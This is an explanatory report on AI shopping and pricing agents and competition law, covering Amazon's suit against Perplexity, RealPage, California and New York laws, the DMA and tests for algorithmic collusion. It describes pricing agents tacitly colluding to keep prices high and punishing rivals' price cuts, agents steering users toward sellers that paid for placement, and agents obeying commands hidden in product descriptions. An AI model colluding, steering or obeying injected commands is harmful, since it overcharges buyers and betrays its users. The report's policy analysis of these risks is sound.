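The court case concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser, which can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, Comet sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

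Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent useful to Amazon. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Facebook could shut out another company's service, even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it, because any access after Facebook told the company to stop was unauthorised.

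A district court in California found Amazon's evidence strong and, in March 2026, temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon's site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, which had also decided the Facebook case, lifted the ban on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon, the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity is unlikely to have broken the law. The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

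Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. It ended a temporary ban and sent the case back to the lower court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that no appeals court had faced the question before and that the judges answered it only for the facts of this case. Comet works through a browser on the user's own computer. A court might rule differently on an agent that shops from its provider's servers while the user is asleep.

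The ruling probably prevents Amazon from using anti-hacking law against an agent like Comet, but it does not oblige Amazon to let agents in. Amazon can still try to keep them out by technical means.

### Why Amazon refuses agents and Shopify admits them

In September, less than two weeks after the court's second decision, Amazon blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse, but Meta refused. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

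Shopify, which supplies software to online shops, allowed Muse access. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) attributes the split to how the companies earn money. Retailers like Amazon want people to look at their pages so they can sell advertising and suggest further purchases. An agent that fetches one item and leaves does not look at advertisements.

Suppose a retailer earns $8 from a typical order, plus $3 from advertising and $2 from items the shopper adds on impulse. An order from an agent earns only the $8. If the retailer blocks agents, it earns $13 from each user who returns to shop without one and nothing from those who go elsewhere. Blocking is therefore more profitable if fewer than 38 percent of users leave. A platform that earns $1.50 per order and nothing from advertising loses money by blocking agents if even one user leaves.

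Most of Muse's users will probably return to Amazon, at least while they are used to shopping there themselves. Blocking an agent becomes more expensive for a retailer as people leave more of their shopping to the agent and stop checking which shops it can't reach. Smaller retailers already face that risk because shoppers may not notice that they are missing.

Agents may also help small shops compete. One provider told the Autorité de la concurrence that agents make competition between merchants more equal, because an agent can recommend a small shop as readily as a large one if the offer fits the request. The provider has an obvious interest in that view, and the mock store experiments suggest that agents can favour some products for poor reasons. Still, a small shop that sells through its own website has less to lose from agents than a marketplace that charges for good positions.

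Amazon's stated reasons are worth taking seriously even if it also has a commercial motive. Screenshots from a logged-in account can contain addresses and past orders, and the customer may not realise that another company receives them. An agent can also buy the wrong thing or follow a command hidden in a product description, as some older models did in Microsoft's simulated marketplace. The customer will probably then ask the retailer for a refund. If agents don't identify themselves, a retailer can't easily tell a customer's assistant from a fraudster's bot.

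Retailers also lose data on what people look at before they buy, and the authority accepts that this could make their recommendations worse. But the interests of retailers and customers overlap only in part, because browsing records also help a shop sell more, and personal data may be safer with one company than with two.

Most of the security concerns justify rules on how agents may enter a retailer's site, but not a full ban. Rules could require an agent to identify itself, prove that the user has authorised it and see only what the purchase requires. Amazon runs its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, so it does not object to automated shopping as such. If every large retailer admitted only its own agent, users would again have to compare shops by hand.

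Shared technical standards offer a compromise. One that Google developed with Shopify, Walmart and others lets the retailer remain the official seller and keep its relationship with the customer. PPC Land reports that Amazon and Meta joined the standard's steering group in April 2026, so Amazon may be holding out for better terms. A scan of more than 3 million websites in May found the standard on only 26.

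Amazon's block also limits agents' bargaining power, because an agent that cannot place orders with a retailer has few orders to withhold, and its users can still buy there themselves. The block therefore protects Amazon from pooled demand as well as from lost advertising. At present, the largest retailer seems to have more bargaining power than the agents.

This could change quickly. Cheq, a company that checks whether visitors to websites are genuine agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic in the 45 days after the release of Muse and similar products (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). But Cheq sells protection to worried retailers, and the rise started from a tiny base. If agents were 0.01 percent of visits before the rise, they would be about 1 percent after it.

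### The missing price data

None of this evidence measures the prices that language-model agents set or pay at scale. Anthropic's Project Deal came closest, but its market was limited to employees of one company. The German study covers thousands of stations but examines older software. The French figures cover language-model agents but count users and visits rather than prices.

Researchers could study German petrol prices because the law makes stations publish them, but nothing similar exists for agents. A provider knows what its agents bought, and a retailer knows what it charged other customers for the same product, but a study would need both sets of data. Researchers could avoid this by having agents and people buy the same list of goods at the same time, ideally from some shops that can recognise agents and some that can't. This would show whether agents find better prices and whether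 sellers charge them differently.

To study sellers, researchers would first have to find out which firms use agents. The signs that revealed pricing software in Germany, such as frequent price changes, may not work, because a shop that consults a language model once a day changes its prices no more often than a human manager does.

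## Competition law and the tools it offers

Suppose two rival retailers sell similar running shoes that cost each of them $100 a pair. Each has its own pricing agent, and both agents run on the same company's model. The agents read each other's posted prices but exchange no messages and share no private data. Under ordinary competition the price would be about $147, but the agents settle on $181. (These are prices from the two-seller pricing game, multiplied by 100.) Buyers overpay by $34 a pair, and under current law the retailers would probably keep the extra money.

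### Bans on agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Both also apply to buyers, so firms that agree to hold down their bids for an input can break the law.

Neither US nor EU law on collusion bans high prices or monitoring competitors. The US Supreme Court has described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful", and the EU's top court lets firms adapt intelligently to what they expect their rivals to do. The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic reason in 1962, arguing that a court can order rivals to stop meeting but can hardly order a seller to set prices as if it had no rivals.

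This protects the shoe retailers. Their agents' notes could describe a plan to match any price cut without that plan counting as an agreement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked in 2017 whether the law needed a wider definition of agreement because of algorithms. Neither the United States nor the EU has adopted one for the economy as a whole.

Because the retailers share a model, a lawyer might try to argue that this is hub-and-spoke collusion, with the provider as the hub. Each retailer has a contract with the provider, but the case also needs a link between the retailers themselves. Courts have sometimes inferred that link from limited evidence. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter asking for minimum ticket prices. Each distributor could see that the others had received it, and the US Supreme Court inferred an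 agreement among them from the way they complied. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3 percent. The EU's top court held that authorities could presume an agency had joined in the collusion if it knew of the message and did not object.

In both cases the hub made a proposal about prices, and the firms knew their rivals had received the same one. The provider of a general-purpose model makes no such proposal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. The shoe retailers could rely on similar reasoning, unless the provider sold its model as a way to avoid price wars and both retailers knew this.

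### RealPage and private data

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. Renters began suing it and about 50 large landlords in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The federal government filed its own suit in August 2024.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government accused RealPage and the landlords of sharing private data through the software and agreeing to use software designed to align their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, alleging that competitors could not keep up without a similar store of landlords' data. The monopolisation claim could matter for agent providers because it treats pooled user data as a source of market power in itself.

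Each landlord licensed the software separately, so the government still had to show an agreement linking the landlords to one another. In a July 2026 filing about the landlord Willow Bridge, the US Department of Justice argues that landlords who used the software understood that it would probably align their prices. Evidence of such an understanding would be harder to find for a general-purpose model, because firms buy those models for many reasons other than pricing.

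RealPage settled with the government in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Its software can now generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information to recommend a rent. RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Existing models may consider which state a building is in but no smaller area, and new models cannot consider even the state.

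The settlement also changes features that pushed rents up. Previously, the software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data, and could recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200. If a landlord now allows recommendations up to 5 percent above the ceiling ($2,310), the software must also be able to go 5 percent below the floor ($1,710). RealPage may no longer require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so.

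The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for at least three years, and the government can inspect the software's code.

These terms would not help the shoe buyers, because the retailers' agents use only public prices, as the simulated sellers in Fish and colleagues' study do. The terms are more useful against the feedback loop in Cao and Hu's theory, because they bar RealPage from training its models on rents, except for one that predicts whether tenants will renew. That would make it hard for the models to learn that high rents are profitable.

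Renters will share a separate fund of $359,925,000, which a court in Tennessee approved in October 2026. It covers people who rented from users of the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies deny wrongdoing and no court has decided who was right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. So the best-known case about pricing software leaves the main legal question open. Several states are still pursuing their own claims, as Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports.

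The fund may also be too small to deter much, at about $51 million for each year it covers. If the software priced 3 million apartments, landlords could cover the whole fund by raising rent about $1.40 a month per apartment over those years.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) regulates any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. The law took effect in January 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). It has no exception for public data, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out, so it could well cover the shoe retailers' shared model.

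The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm only when it is part of a conspiracy, which was probably illegal already. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025) describes this part of the bill as a clarification. Lawmakers considered banning algorithms that use competitors' private data but dropped the idea (Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025)).

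The law also bans coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price, whether or not there is an agreement. It doesn't define coercion, but Alston & Bird infer from legislative materials that the term includes penalising a firm that declines a recommendation. A provider that cut off retailers for charging less than its agent suggested would risk liability.

The most important change may be that people who sue under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent action, only facts that make a conspiracy plausible. Shoe buyers could then get far enough in a lawsuit to demand the agents' prompts and notes, which might show whether there was an agreement.

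New York went further, but only for housing. New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025) covers software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of such software is treated as party to an unlawful agreement, even without proof of contact between landlords. The law took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Foley & Lardner.

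Processing includes using the data to train an algorithm, so the law may reach beyond specialised rent software. If a provider trained a general-purpose model on several landlords' chats and the model then recommended a rent, that might meet all three conditions. It is less clear whether an agent that reads rents on public websites collects them "from" landlords.

The table applies federal and California law to four versions of the shoe case. No court has ruled on these facts, so the answers are predictions.

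| What happened | Federal law | California |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reads only public prices | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, but easier to sue over |
| The provider uses each retailer's private data to advise the other | Unlawful on the government's RealPage theory, if the retailers understood this | Similar, and easier to sue over |
| The provider penalises a retailer that rejects its price | Unlawful if it forms part of an agreement | Probably unlawful |
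| The agents exchange messages and agree on $181 | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |

In the last version, the retailers could argue that no person agreed to anything. But a firm is usually responsible for those who act on its behalf, and a court would be wary of letting it escape liability by delegating the conversation to software.

California's law also applies to buying. Its definition of price includes pay for employees and contractors, so two employers whose shared agent helped them agree to hold down wages could break it. But its definition of "person" excludes end consumers, so an agent that shops for a million of them doesn't seem to count as a common pricing algorithm, which would leave ordinary buying groups outside the law.

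### Abuse of dominance

Pooling involves a single provider, so the main question is whether that provider is dominant. Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolisation, and Article 102 of the EU treaty bans abuse of a dominant position. American courts rarely find monopoly power below a market share of 50 percent, and the European Commission has long considered dominance unlikely below 40 percent. In Agranat and Gal's example, the agent represents 25 percent of Target's buyers, well below both thresholds.

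In 1999 the Commission found British Airways dominant as a buyer of travel agents' services, although the airline accounted for only 39.7 percent of the tickets that British agents sold.

The answer may depend on how a court defines the market. If 40 percent of Target's buyers use agents, a provider that represents 25 percent of all buyers represents 62.5 percent of those who use agents. A court might accept this narrower market if retailers could reach those buyers only through their agent. That is doubtful while people use several agents and still visit shops themselves.

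Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position, not dominance itself. It lists unfair purchase prices as a possible abuse, but a discount that a provider negotiates from a large retailer and passes on to consumers would be hard to call unfair. A small supplier that depends on one agent might do better under French or German law, which can protect dependent firms even from buyers that are not dominant. Such rules suit agents better than market-wide thresholds, since the same agent can be vital to a small hotel and unimportant to Target.

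So far, European authorities have used the law on abuse of dominance to protect rival agents' access to users. WhatsApp's terms for businesses barred all AI assistants except Meta's own from the service. Meta then offered access for a fee, but the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said rivals could not afford it.

On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' access to WhatsApp while it investigates (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had five working days to comply and could not charge for access. The order was the Commission's first of this kind since 2019 (The Straits Times, 2026, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*). It can last until June 2029, and ignoring it could cost Meta up to 10 percent of its annual revenue.

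Meta said it would appeal. It objects that OpenAI and other very large companies will get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for. This is a reasonable objection to the price, but a weaker one to giving rivals access. The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

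The Commission relied on Meta's strength in messaging, so it didn't have to show that any AI assistant was dominant. Dominance law can therefore stop a company from using a platform it already dominates to win the market for agents, but it is less useful against a provider that grows large because people like its agent.

### The Digital Markets Act

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates very large platforms as gatekeepers for particular services, without having to prove dominance. Gatekeepers must then follow a list of duties. The law presumes that a service qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and belongs to a company above a certain size.

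The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has covered virtual assistants from the start. Designating a shopping agent as one would mainly limit steering, because a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of others. But the DMA bans price-parity demands only for "online intermediation services", such as marketplaces. If the agent were designated only as a virtual assistant, the gatekeeper could still ask sellers not to charge less elsewhere. Nothing in the DMA would stop a gatekeeper from bargaining hard for its users or lower the prices they pay.

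The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, none of which is a virtual assistant. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a gatekeeper, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. An AI tool that is an integral part of a designated service is already covered, so gatekeepers' duties may apply to an agent inside Google Search but not to ChatGPT.

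The Digital Markets Act (DMA) could reach independent agents without a new law. In its review, the Commission decided that the DMA needs no amendment, but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants and consider using its existing powers to update gatekeepers' duties for AI. Accounts of the review can obscure this possibility. For example, Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, expects the Commission to concentrate on enforcing existing rules instead of expanding their scope.

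The Commission had already opened proceedings under the DMA in January 2026 to specify how Alphabet must let rival AI services work with Android and how it must share search data. People in the EU can also authorise other companies to receive their Amazon purchase history. An agent could use that history to learn what its user likes to buy, even if Amazon won't let it place an order.

### Consumer law and loyalty

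Consumer law is mainly useful against steering. The shoe retailers don't deceive anyone by displaying a price of $181, but an agent may well mislead its user if it presents a shoe as the best offer because the seller paid for the recommendation. The DRCF is worried about undisclosed partnerships of this kind.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a member of the DRCF, published work on agents and consumer law in March 2026. Its enforcement powers are unusually strong. Since April 2025 it has been able to rule that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover without first going to court. British law also requires sellers to include unavoidable fees in the advertised price, but not the avoidable fees that cause the hidden-fee problem.

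*N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* (Public.Law) requires merchants to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. People may ignore such notices, but an agent could respond by asking for the price again without identifying its user.

A duty of loyalty would go further than a ban on deception. Lawyers and many brokers must put their clients' interests first and may not take secret commissions. The law is unsettled on whether an AI agent's provider owes its users a similar duty, and calling the software an "agent" is not enough to establish one.

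A British case about car loans suggests that courts won't impose a duty of loyalty on every intermediary. Car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commission from the lenders. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the dealers owed the customers no such duty, because everyone in the deal was pursuing their own interests. One customer still won under a law on unfair credit, partly because the commission equalled 55 percent of the total cost of his loan. An AI agent provider that promises to shop solely for its user looks more like a broker than a car dealer does, but its terms of service could weaken the argument that it owes the user loyalty.

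Legislators could impose the duty directly, perhaps by requiring providers to rank offers by their value to the user, disclose payments from sellers and pass on rebates. The duty would not prevent coordination and could even encourage it. The shoe retailers' agents, for example, served their users very well by holding the price at $181.

### Switching and open standards

How far a provider can steer its users depends on how hard it is for them to switch agents. If teaching a new agent their habits would take a user $60 worth of time, the old agent can cost them up to $60 in bad purchases before switching is worthwhile. If users could transfer their history in $5 worth of time, the limit would fall to $5.

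France's Autorité de la concurrence wants users to be able to change agents without losing much information or functionality, and large companies to let independent agents work with their services. It also recommends that standards for agent shopping be open and not controlled by a dominant company. It asks the European Commission to consider extending the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to marketplaces that distribute AI models and, if it does so, to guarantee developers fair access to them. Among the issues for competition authorities, it highlights large companies' investments in competing agent developers, users' ability to replace default agents, and the way agents rank offers.

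Such an opinion isn't binding, and companies that profit from locked-in users have little reason to follow it. But the authority says it will keep monitoring these risks and does not rule out enforcement.

Where a larger agent gets better prices, easier switching might speed up tipping, because people can join the largest agent more easily. But they could also leave more easily if it began to exploit them, so portability is still likely to help users overall.

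Another risk is that open standards could help sellers collude. If every shop publishes prices that shoppers' agents can read instantly, competitors' pricing agents can read them too, and could detect any seller undercutting a collusive price. A standard could reduce this risk by letting shoppers' agents request private quotes, although a seller could pose as a shopper.

### Testing pricing agents

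None of these tools deals well with the original shoe case. Joseph Harrington proposed a more direct approach in 2018, in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. He would ban pricing algorithms with certain collusive properties, such as rewarding a rival for keeping its price high and punishing it for cutting its price, whether or not firms had agreed to use them. Authorities could examine the code or feed the algorithm made-up market data and watch how it responds.

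This partly answers Turner's objection, because a court can order a firm to remove a punishment rule from its software, even though it can't inspect or rewrite a manager's expectations.

Reading a language model's code would reveal little. A tester would need the whole set-up, including the prompt, the data and the notes, because a few lines in a prompt can change prices substantially. A provider can test its model before release, but those tests would miss some problems because the provider doesn't know what prompts its users will write. A firm using the model would have to repeat its own tests after every major update.

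In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang propose testing a seller's records instead of its software. The seller passes if, for each price it charged, no other price would have earned it noticeably more on the occasions when it charged that price. This resembles the swap-regret standard, which rules out collusion in the simplest pricing game.

A shoe retailer would fail the test because, with its rival at $181, it could have earned 12 percent more per round by charging about $162 but repeatedly did not. An authority using the test would not have to find an agreement or prove what the agent intended. The seller's prices would need to vary enough to reveal how buyers respond, and Hartline and colleagues show that a good pricing algorithm can collect the necessary data.

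The test's result depends on the retailer's costs. If the shoes cost the retailer $139 instead of $100, $181 would be its best price even without collusion, so a retailer could pass by exaggerating its costs. A retailer that used a careless fixed markup could also fail, even though its agent would never punish a rival's price cut. Forcing a simulated rival to cut its price, as Tran and Yu did, would help to distinguish such a retailer from a colluding one.

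A positive result on any such test should prompt an investigation, not be treated as proof of guilt. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents enforce high prices, and a test detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It flags 18 enforcers and 49 other agents, so only about 27 percent of the flagged agents enforce high prices.

### Whether to act now

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre often sceptical of regulation, argues that existing law is enough and that early rules would deter new companies. Compliance does cost small firms more per user. If it costs $5 million a year, a provider with a billion users pays half a cent per user, while one with 100,000 users pays $50.

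Most respondents to the French inquiry also prefer stable rules. They argued that many laws already apply and that new standards take too long to develop when the technology changes so quickly. The Autorité broadly agrees, and recommends applying existing law fully, trying non-binding guidance first and leaving any new regulation to the EU.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, argues that delay locks in gatekeepers. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Ribera about WhatsApp, that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". The RealPage case supports their point about delay, since renters waited almost four years for a settlement and still have no ruling on whether the software was legal. Views also vary among those consulted, and a sizeable group in the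 Commission's own consultation wanted it to revise the DMA, in particular to address new challenges.

The worry about deterring entry is weakest for rules that apply only to the largest companies. The DMA imposes no compliance costs on companies that aren't gatekeepers, and designating a dominant agent as a gatekeeper could make it easier for small agents to reach users. The worry is stronger for general duties, such as compulsory testing of every pricing agent, which a small shop could not afford. Legislators could limit that duty to large providers and firms with many sales.

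Existing law has worked quickly on access to users when authorities chose to use it. The Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp six months after announcing its investigation, so the French advice to start with current powers is sensible for access cases. That advice offers much less to the people who buy the shoes. The retailers never agreed on anything, so existing law permits their conduct, and enforcing that law faster or more fully would not make it illegal.
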